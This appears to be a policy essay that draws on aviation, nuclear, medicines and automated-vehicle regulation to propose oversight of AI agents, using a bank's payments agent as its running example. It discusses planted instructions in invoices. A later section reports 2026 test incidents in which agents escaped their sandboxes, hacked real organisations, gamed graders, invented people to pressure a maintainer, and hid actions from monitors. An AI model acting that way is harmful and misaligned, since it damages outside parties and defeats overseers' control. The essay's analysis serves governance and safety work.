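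The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after changes to both the aircraft and its operation. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would activate only if both sensors agreed, act only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than the pilots could counteract with the control column. Pilots had to complete the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. Airlines had to test each aircraft's sensors and fly it without passengers before returning it to service.

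### A reactor design without a site

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) describes three steps. ONR and the designer first spend about 12 months agreeing what to assess. ONR then spends 12 months looking for fundamental obstacles and another 24 assessing selected parts in detail. For full acceptance, a design typically has to satisfy ONR on 22 topics, including fuel, security and human factors.

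ONR assesses the design against a "generic site envelope", a range of site conditions such as earthquake strength. Acceptance means that ONR is confident a company could build and operate the reactor safely and securely on a site within that range, subject to further assessment of the actual site. Acceptance lasts ten years, and ONR won't re-examine what it has accepted unless a later change affects it. The UK EPR, a French design that completed its assessment in 2012, is being built at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, where different companies hold the site licences. An evaluation authority could similarly save deployers work by testing a model once and letting hospitals, banks and software firms all rely on the results.

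When ONR cannot settle a question because it depends on the site, the operator's choices or equipment not yet built, it can record the question as an "assessment finding", which the future operator must resolve. The Environment Agency, which assesses reactor designs alongside ONR, does the same. Under one finding in *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, the future operator of a Chinese-designed reactor must make arrangements to manage the assumptions and commitments behind the reactor's environmental protections. No operator had a licence to build that reactor in Britain by April 2026, but any future applicant will know what remains to be done.

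An evaluation authority could publish similar findings about models. If it had tested a model only on typed invoices, it could tell deployers to test the model on scanned invoices before using it to process them. The bank would learn more from that than from a passing result, because it would know which evidence it still had to collect.

ONR's process gives less support for approving a model by itself. ONR refuses to assess an isolated safety system, such as a new kind of control technology, because it can't reach a balanced judgement about a component without the rest of the design. A general-purpose model is more like that component than a complete power station. To judge whether a model is safe to use for payments, an authority would have to test it inside a specified system, with particular tools, permissions and checks. The result would apply only to deployments close to that specification,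 much as a reactor's acceptance depends on the site envelope.

### The operator's licence

A company needs a site licence before it installs or operates a reactor, even if the design has been through the generic assessment. Design acceptance isn't required for a licence and doesn't guarantee one. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), each licence names one company and one site, and the company can't transfer it. The company must show that it has the organisation and procedures to manage nuclear safety. Even with a licence, it needs ONR's permission before it starts construction that affects nuclear safety.

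ONR normally attaches 36 standard conditions to a licence. Most set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. The table lists six of them, from ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), with what each might mean for the bank.

| Condition | What the nuclear operator must do | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10: Training | Train everyone responsible for operations that may affect safety | Train payment approvers with realistic fraudulent invoices |
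| 22: Modifications | Classify changes by their importance to safety and control them accordingly | Assess a new model, tool or instruction before adopting it |
| 23: Operating rules | Produce a safety case that identifies the necessary limits, and stay within them | Justify the agent's payment limit in writing |
| 27: Safety devices | Run the plant only if suitable safety devices are connected and working | Stop payments whenever the account-number check is offline |
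| 31: Shutdown | Shut down if ONR orders it, and restart only with ONR's consent | Suspend the agent if the financial supervisor orders it |
| 36: Organisational capability | Maintain enough money and staff, and control organisational changes that may affect safety | Assess the effect on reviews before cutting the accounts team |

Condition 36 covers a risk that no model test can detect. If the bank halves its accounts team, each approver has twice as many payments to check, and b may rise even though the software hasn't changed. The AI Act's oversight duty doesn't explicitly require an assessment before such a cut.

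Licensing every deployer would be excessive. Britain has about three dozen licensed nuclear sites, while a popular model may have many thousands of business customers. An operating approval makes most sense where a single failure could do enormous damage, such as when an agent controls part of the electricity grid. Other deployers could adopt the useful licence conditions without needing a licence.

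### Why the operator must understand the design

ONR holds the licensed operator responsible for a reactor's design even if another company created it. The operator must have a "design authority", the part of its organisation that understands the design and protects its safety throughout the plant's life. ONR expects the design authority to have "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is" (*Design Authority Capability*, 2025). Over several decades, parts will age, suppliers will discontinue equipment and managers will want to change procedures. When making such changes, someone who doesn't know why a safeguard exists may remove it to save money.

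The design authority must report to the company's board and be independent of the staff who run the plant. It can reject changes to the design and recommend suspending operations. It may pay the original designer for specialist advice, but it can't delegate overall responsibility, and it must know enough to judge the advice it receives. The MAX's pilots didn't know about software that could override them, and a plant operator with the same gap in its knowledge would fall far short of this standard.

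No bank could meet that standard for a language model, since even the developer can't fully explain why the model behaves as it does. But the bank can understand the system around the model. It should know which version testers examined, how they assumed it would be used, which failures they found and why each safeguard exists. Otherwise, a new manager might remove the account-number check because it delays payments, without realising that it is the main protection against planted instructions. Somebody outside the accounts department should have the authority to refuse such changes.

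Smaller organisations will need help. ONR lets operators of small research reactors rely more on outside experts, and lets a licensed company draw on its parent's technical staff if the company remains responsible and can judge their work. Hospitals could share a central team on the same terms, with someone at each hospital who knows the local process well enough to question the team's advice.

ONR also expects operators to plan for the loss of the original designer, for instance through insolvency or a takeover. AI deployers face this problem much sooner, because developers often retire models after a year or two. The bank should negotiate notice of any change and keep a set of fraudulent invoices for testing the replacement. With an open-weight model, it could keep using the old version indefinitely, but it might have nobody to ask when the model did something unexpected.

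## Conditions of use and later reporting for medicines and automated vehicles

A medicines regulator cannot observe every consultation the way nuclear inspectors can visit every licensed site. It has to influence doctors and pharmacists through the conditions it sets when it approves a drug, and rely on them to report what happens afterwards. An AI evaluation authority would be in a similar position because it would have far too many deployers to visit.

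### What a marketing authorisation covers

A company needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a medicine. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) grants one if the evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks for particular uses, called indications. The authorisation also covers doses, groups of patients and contraindications (circumstances in which doctors should not use the drug).

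These terms limit what the company may advertise, but they usually don't stop a doctor from prescribing the drug for something else, which is called off-label prescribing. Many doctors prescribe the antidepressant trazodone for insomnia, and off-label prescribing is common for children because companies have run few trials on them. The regulator knows how a drug affected the people in the trials but doesn't know the individual patient, as the doctor does.

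The freedom to prescribe off-label depends on controls outside the medicine's authorisation. Doctors could lose their professional licence, and they take on more responsibility when they depart from the approved use. An employee who tries a general-purpose assistant on a new task usually has no such licence. EU law is also stricter about new uses of AI than about off-label prescribing, since a bank that used the assistant to assess loan applicants could take on all the duties of a provider.

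### Reports of side effects

Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials suffers liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one case in 1,000 patients. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer liver failure. Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with other illnesses.

Britain set up its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any reaction they suspect a medicine caused, without having to prove it. Reporting is voluntary for them, but companies must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days.

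The number of reports doesn't give the rate of a side effect, because many cases go unreported. Regulators partly get round this by comparing drugs. Suppose that a of the n reports about one drug concern liver failure, and that c of the m reports about all other drugs do. The proportional reporting ratio is

(a / n) ÷ (c / m).

If liver failure appears in 30 of 600 reports about a new drug (5%) and 5,000 of 500,000 reports about other drugs (1%), its share of reports is five times as high for the new drug. That is a reason to investigate, though doctors may have given the drug to people whose livers were already failing. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The comparison can still be informative if people under-report different drugs and reactions to a similar extent.

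An evaluation authority could compare AI models in the same way. A single report of a payments agent obeying a planted instruction is weak evidence of a problem with the model, but the authority should investigate if such reports made up five times as large a share of one model's reports as of the other models'. Deployers would have to use a common form and identify the exact version of the model, as the MHRA asks for the batch number of a vaccine. They would also have to know that something had gone wrong, which may be less obvious than a side effect such as a rash, because a supplier may blame a missing payment on the post.

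### Valproate and its conditions

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, the child has roughly a 10% risk of a physical birth defect and a 30–40% risk of a developmental disorder. But some people's seizures don't respond to anything else, and uncontrolled epilepsy can kill, so a ban would also do serious harm. Since April 2018, the MHRA has instead allowed women and girls who could become pregnant to take valproate only under a Pregnancy Prevention Programme.

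The programme requires effective contraception and a yearly specialist review, at which the patient signs a form acknowledging the risks. Two specialists must also now consider the case independently, according to the Care Quality Commission's *High risk medicines valproate*. They must record either that no other treatment is effective or tolerated, or that there are compelling reasons why the reproductive risks don't apply. Pharmacists must remind women of the risks and give them a card each time they dispense valproate, according to the MHRA's *Valproate medicines*.

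The *Annual Risk Acknowledgement Form for Female Patients* (2025) warns that prescribing valproate to these patients outside the programme is contraindicated and unlicensed, even if the patient has made an informed choice. The same tablet for the same illness can therefore be licensed or unlicensed, depending on what the clinic has done. But an unlicensed prescription isn't automatically illegal, so others must enforce the condition, including the inspectors who check pharmacies' compliance and the bodies that can discipline doctors.

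A pharmacist who finds that a woman has no signed form must still dispense the valproate and send her to her family doctor for a referral. This is sensible because stopping the drug suddenly could cause seizures, but it means the pharmacist's check, which is the last one, can't block a prescription.

For decades, American regulators required a stricter check for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Pharmacies needed recent blood-test results before supplying it. The US Food and Drug Administration ended the compulsory programme in 2025, after concluding that it was no longer necessary and that ending it would improve access to the drug. The agency still recommends the tests.

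Whether a check should block an action depends on how much harm a delay would do. The bank can safely hold a payment while someone phones the supplier. If the hospital had to stop using its referral tool because a consultant had missed a training course, patients could wait longer for urgent care unless someone was ready to sort the letters by hand.

Clinicians didn't fully follow the valproate conditions at first. About a year after the programme began, the MHRA's *Valproate medicines and serious harms in pregnancy* reported that patient surveys showed that more effort was needed to achieve "full and timely compliance". The agency revised the form, later added the second specialist, and updated the materials again in June 2025 (MHRA's *Valproate* (2025)).

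The programme's effect is harder to show. The MHRA has charted valproate prescribing from January 2018 to June 2024 against the date of each measure, but it warns that the timing doesn't prove the measures caused any change. A fall in prescriptions also wouldn't show that the remaining patients had proper reviews. An evaluation authority that made human review a condition of using a model would face the same problem. Before the condition takes effect, the authority should decide how it will measure compliance. Ideally, it would inspect a random sample of deployers rather than ask them all whether they comply.

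### Two organisations responsible for one journey

Valproate's conditions rely on trained people at the point of use, but a driverless taxi may carry only a passenger who can't drive. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation and gives a person in the driving seat a more limited role.

| Party | Responsibility | Closest equivalent for the payments agent |
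|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally | The agent's developer or vendor |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no responsible user aboard | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | The bank |
| User-in-charge, if the vehicle needs one | Stay fit to drive and take over when the vehicle asks | The employee who handles cases the agent can't |

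The operator's work may include arranging maintenance, helping passengers and sending someone to a broken-down vehicle. Under the plans in the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the operator can hire contractors but remains legally responsible for overseeing the journey. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. The self-driving entity must have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life. No current AI law requires this of a company that sells agents.

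If a vehicle breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the government can fine the self-driving entity or order it to prevent a repeat. The entity is exempt only if the operator's breach of its licensing duties wholly caused the offence. The government can also penalise the operator for its own breach, so neither company can avoid responsibility by showing that the other was partly at fault. Under the same rule, the bank's vendor would remain responsible for an agent that obeyed a planted instruction, even if the bank had also neglected its checks.

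The person in the driving seat isn't liable for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle signals a handover, the Act requires it to give that person enough time to take over and to deal safely with a failure to respond. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping sets the minimum time at ten seconds. This is much safer than the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, which assumed that pilots would respond quickly enough to prevent a crash.

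Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime under the Act, punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, which may make company staff more willing to talk.

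An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, so victims don't have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. No comparable scheme covers a supplier who loses money because of the bank's agent.

### Operating limits

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only for particular locations and circumstances. The authorisation must specify these for each self-driving feature, and how the feature is switched on and off. For example, a car might be approved to drive itself on motorways in dry weather, but not in a town or in snow. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

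The draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require a vehicle to recognise its own limits and respond safely when it might exceed them. If snow started to fall, the car might find a safe place to stop or ask its user to take over. A medicine such as valproate can't enforce its own conditions of use, so people have to check whether the patient has signed a form.

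Specified limits also let the regulator act more precisely. If a type of vehicle failed to detect pedestrians in the dark, the government could remove night driving from the authorisation and leave the rest in place. It can also do this temporarily while it investigates a suspected problem. The EU's AI Office has no list of approved uses to amend for a general-purpose model.

The payments agent could also have an operating domain, such as typed invoices for less than $10,000 from existing suppliers. A good operating limit is one that a person or software can check before the system crosses it. Ordinary software can enforce the payment limit and the supplier list, but it can't reliably detect whether an invoice contains a planted instruction, so "free of hostile text" would be useless as a limit.

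The draft principles require vehicles to drive at least as safely as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than average driving. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will drive too few miles to test one. Crashes on British roads kill about five people per billion vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show, by the rule of three, that its rate was no worse. Waymo's peer-reviewed American study covered 56.7 million miles. That was enough to report 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, but far too few miles to establish the death rate.

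Results from one place may not apply in another. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety findings from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. The draft principles would require automated vehicles to be compared with human drivers in similar locations and circumstances.

### How much of the Act is in force

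The division between self-driving entities and licensed operators hasn't taken effect yet. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of that year. The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, which it published in draft in June 2026.

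Some parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a driver. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months. Digital Policy Alert reports that the section on civil penalties for breaking the permit rules did not come into force with the others.

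Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the ordinary private-hire rules, not this scheme. Under those rules, a licensed driver sits at the wheel and stays legally responsible even while software drives. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no company had yet completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. A driverless taxi service there would also need the consent of Transport for London, which regulates the city's taxis.

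The Act is therefore carefully designed but has not yet produced results. In its 2025 call for evidence, the government was still asking when a software change should require a new authorisation and how many vehicles one remote assistant should support at once. Both questions also matter to AI deployers. The second is much like asking how many payments one employee can properly check in a day.

### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

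A medicine has indications and a car is for driving, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so calling a use "off-label" means little. Instead of listing indications, an authority could publish a list of uses for which nobody has adequate evidence, much as Britain's nuclear regulator lists the questions a future operator must resolve.

AI models also change faster than drugs. Valproate is the same molecule it was in the 1960s, so doctors can use decades of reports about it, but reports about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. Heavy use partly makes up for this, because a popular model can complete more tasks in a week than a drug has patients in a decade. Reporting can therefore be useful, but only if it takes days or weeks rather than years.

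The most important difference from medicines may be that people deliberately look for weaknesses in AI systems. A fraudster who discovers that a payments agent obeys instructions in tiny type will send more of them, and may tell others. The model's failure therefore increases the share of documents with planted instructions, so last year's low incident rate is a poor guide to next year's. Conditions of use won't restrain the fraudster either.

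AI models also can't always be recalled. In *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, Hoque argues that medicines regulation works because the product is physical and controllable, development is slow, and few companies can enter the market. Open-weight models indeed can't be recalled, because nobody can collect the copies. But a developer that hosts its own model can switch it off for every customer within minutes, whereas no drug company can withdraw tablets from people's homes that quickly.

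### Korzekwa's objection

Another difference is that AI can cause harm before release. Korzekwa (2023) makes this point as part of a broader argument in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, which criticises proposals in which a developer builds an AI system, somebody evaluates it, and the developer either improves it or releases it. These proposals assume that most of the harm from unsafe AI happens after release, and that evaluating the finished system can prevent it.

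Korzekwa thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI. Nobody can yet reliably predict a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. In one experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. In another, a researcher tested simulated organisms in isolation and removed any that had started to reproduce faster. The population evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, then reproduced quickly elsewhere.

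An advanced system could also do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. It might exploit a security flaw or manipulate an employee to gain access to the outside world. Product safety rules keep a product from reaching the public until someone has checked it, so they offer little protection if the system can get out by itself.

Both points look stronger than they did in 2023. Models often consider whether they are being tested, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

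The best reply is that real product regulation starts much earlier than the version Korzekwa criticises. A drug company needs permission before it first gives a new medicine to a volunteer. It normally starts with small doses and a few people, and has to stop if the results are bad enough. A nuclear company needs a licence before it installs a reactor, not just before it sells electricity. An AI regulator could likewise require permission for dangerous training runs and tests, or for a developer's internal use of a powerful model. Korzekwa admits to not being an expert on product safety rules, and says they may be useful in combination with others.

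This reply deals well with harm before release, but only partly with unreliable tests. Medicines regulators also approve products they can't fully evaluate, and then depend on later reports and the courts. A legal scholar writing in Lawfare proposes a similar combination for AI, with strict review before sale and liability for harm afterwards. But a drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial. Later reports help only if the early harm is small enough to learn from, and liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so neither would be much use if a model's first serious failure were a catastrophe.

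Korzekwa's objection is convincing for catastrophic risks, where regulators need control over development as well as release. It is much weaker for misdirected payments or badly ranked referral letters, because deployers can limit each loss and developers can correct the model after the first reports.

### Lessons from all four technologies

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, medicines and automated vehicles have very different powers, but they have settled on several of the same practices.

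| Practice | Aircraft | Reactors | Medicines | Automated vehicles in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control risky tests before approval | Permission for test flights | Licence before installation | Permission for trials | Permits for driverless passenger pilots |
| State the limits of the approval | Operating limits in the flight manual | Range of site conditions | Indications and contraindications | Locations and circumstances |
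| Give the user separate duties | Airline | Site licensee | Prescriber and pharmacist | Licensed operator (planned) |
| Collect reports from use | Defect reports | Incident reports | Yellow Card reports | Incident monitoring (planned) |
| Review important changes | Amended type certificate | Control of modifications | Changes to the authorisation | Rules on software updates (undecided) |

Stated limits on use and reports of problems in use are the easiest measures to apply to AI, because neither requires the authority to declare a model safe. The authority could tell deployers what it had tested, and deployers could report what went wrong. Separate duties for users are also practical, although the valproate programme shows that somebody has to check whether people perform them. If developers updated their models each week, reviewing every change would overwhelm the authority. It would need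 a rule for deciding which changes to review, and the British government hasn't yet settled on one even for automated vehicles.

Current AI laws most clearly lack control over risky tests. The EU's AI Act largely leaves out models still in development, and California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but not to get permission for a dangerous experiment. A drug company needs more official approval to try a new compound on ten volunteers than an AI company needs to test whether its newest model can break into computers.

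## Risks that neither the regulator nor the deployer covers

Tests of that kind went wrong at three organisations in 2026, and AI agents attacked real companies and people as a result. None of the models' customers was involved, so no deployer could have prevented the attacks. No regulator was responsible for supervising the tests either.

Some risks go uncovered because no law makes anyone responsible for them. Others go uncovered because the responsible party lacks the staff, information or legal reach to carry out its duty. The first problem requires new law, but a second duty to monitor an AI agent wouldn't help a small firm that already can't meet its existing one.

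| Risk | Who has a duty now | Why the risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and internal use before release | The developer, in some US states; disputed in the EU | Most duties begin at release |
| Changes to a hosted model | The developer, for some changes | Deployers may not hear of them |
| A flaw discovered in an open-weight model | The developer, mainly before release | Nobody can correct or recall the copies |
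| Agents from different organisations interacting | Nobody | Each organisation sees only its own agent |
| One model failing everywhere at once | Some sector regulators | They see only their own sector |
| Small influences on many people | Developers of the most advanced models | The effects are very hard to measure |
| Small deployers | The deployer | It lacks the staff |
| Private users | Nobody on the user's side | The law on deployers leaves out personal use |
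| Developers abroad | The developer, if the law applies to it | The regulator may be unable to enforce the duty |

### The incidents of summer 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. In many training environments, agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both through software that the company's research systems shared. They used this software as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the software, which wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't understand how the agents had used it. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

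One of these tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks set up a new board, pooled what they found, and broke into Hugging Face and other systems to look for answers. Most of them had already got the secret answer by cheating, but they carried on because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI first noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected its own agents to the intrusion a day later.

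OpenAI ran these tests without the protections its customers get, such as automatic review of an agent's actions. It also did not use its software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

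OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers.

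The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was real and continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected it was real but then concluded that it was simulated after all. A newer research model stopped. The tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, which the company says would have blocked all of this behaviour. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and plans closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

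The third organisation was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

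AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough. It is now limiting that access, adding live monitoring, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Some of the agents received a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. The faulty prompt and the open internet access may help explain why 10 of 122 runs went wrong at AISI, compared with only 6 of 141,006 at Anthropic. Both rates are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

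The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the three events as one, because different controls failed and the remedies differ. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic wrongly thought it had one, and AISI had chosen to leave internet access open.

### Would good practice have prevented them?

The British AI minister told Parliament on 7 September that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). This is easy to believe of the Anthropic and AISI incidents, because Anthropic or its supplier could have checked whether internet access was on, and AISI could have limited where its agents went.

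It is less obvious for OpenAI, whose agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. In that case the minister's claim depends on monitoring. OpenAI's estimate supports the claim, although the company was testing its monitors on an attack it already understood. Staff had also seen warning signs in May, so better detection might not have been enough unless someone also had the authority to stop the tests and a reason to do so.

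Narayan adds that the organisations attacked had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. Yet Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Potential victims can reduce this risk, but a regulator shouldn't assume that compliance with a standard will protect them.

During these tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were in the same position as the bank with its payments agent. Each chose the task, decided what the agents could reach and who would watch them, and could stop them. An authority that waited for a finished model would have acted too late. AISI's case is the most awkward because it is also the public evaluator. A government that pays for more of this dangerous testing therefore also creates more of this risk.

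Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work. The newsletter attacksurfaceai reports that OpenAI temporarily paused access to another internally deployed model after it bypassed company controls and, in a separate case, disguised its actions from a monitor. Employees may have such models for some time before customers do. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites METR's finding that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

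### How far EU law reaches into a developer's own work

The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers a model that only its developer uses, because it excludes models that are still in development and not yet on the market.

Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrower than it looks. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to be of much use to a company's staff, so internal use will nearly always involve such a system. On this reading, if a developer gave its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, the underlying model could fall under the Act.

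The same recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines likewise count in-house use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses one model to build the next one it sells would struggle to argue that this use isn't essential to its product.

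The Act has two further exceptions. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads this exception narrowly and suggests borrowing the distinction in EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and product development. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

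The testing exception is the larger problem. If Pistillo is right, the Act covers much of a developer's everyday internal use but is weakest on tests, and all three of the summer's incidents happened during tests. Regulators have a better argument about a model already on sale, since its developer must manage its systemic risks, but OpenAI's research model was never going to be sold.

The Commission is testing these limits. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asks, among other things, whether models run in environments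 they can't break out of. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers testing, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that anything kept in-house is exempt.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. These powers would have little effect on a model that has no customers. The useful order would be to stop a test or require better containment. The Office's capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people.

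American state law is clearer on this point. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. According to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Illinois law also explicitly mentions development, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The commentary adds that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes.

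Only the organisation running a test can stop it in time, so the law should give that organisation the operator's duties, whether it is a company or a public institute. Outside investigators could then find out why the controls failed. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar earlier incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The warning signs that OpenAI missed had appeared weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so an investigator who can't choose which dates to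 examine may miss the most important decision.

### Changes after the evaluation

A developer that tests and releases a model carefully may still change it the following month. Suppose the bank's model acts on 1% of planted instructions, as in the earlier example, and the developer then updates it under the same name. The new version is better at arithmetic but acts on 3% of planted instructions, so the bank should expect a wrong payment every 17 months instead of every 50. The bank would probably see nothing unusual for a year, and the authority's published result would still describe the old version, which would no longer be in use.

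Unannounced updates also make the deployer's own evidence unreliable. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an organisation can learn from its existing logs before it changes an agent, such as by adding a stricter check. The method replays each logged run up to the first point where the new rule would have acted differently. This works only if nothing else has changed and the agent doesn't behave differently because it has information about the new rule. An unannounced change to a tool, or to the model behind a fixed name, violates the first condition.

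Even when both assumptions hold, an ordinary log may not show when the harm occurred, which the deployer needs to know to judge whether a new rule would have prevented it. In one of the paper's examples, software gives four steps of a run risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new rule that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would have stopped it at the third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, the deployer can't tell whether the rule would have prevented it, because the harm may have occurred at the second step.

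A rule that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder still to assess, because the log contains no refusals and therefore doesn't show what the agent does after one. In an experiment with a coding agent, a log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such rules. Zhao and colleagues then reran only the runs that each rule would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the agent's working environment. This led to the same decisions as a live trial but took half as many calls to the agent. A deployer can do this only if it has already saved those copies, and few small firms will have thought to do so.

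The system around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI later measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but a company that connects the same model to its own tools creates a system that differs from both ChatGPT and the bare model that testers examined, so it has to measure the rate itself.

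Deployers cause some of these changes themselves. If the software firm lets its coding agent publish programs as well as edit them, it has created a system that no outside tester has seen. The firm knows it has made the change but may not realise that the old evidence no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues mention a company that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data.

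An authority couldn't re-examine every version. The earlier review of Google DeepMind's safety argument took about four person-months. At that rate, the AI Office's 36 evaluators could complete 108 reviews a year if they did nothing else. According to 虎嗅网, the Office sent its first requests to more than 30 developers. If each updated one model a month, there would be more than 360 new versions a year. So the developer has to cover most of this risk, by telling its customers about each change and keeping the old version available while they test the new one. The deployer can cover the risk from changes it makes itself.

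### Open-weight models without a supplier

The deployer of an open-weight model controls which version it runs, so nobody else can change the model without the deployer knowing. But the deployer may have no supplier. If researchers find a serious flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and may not know who has the old one.

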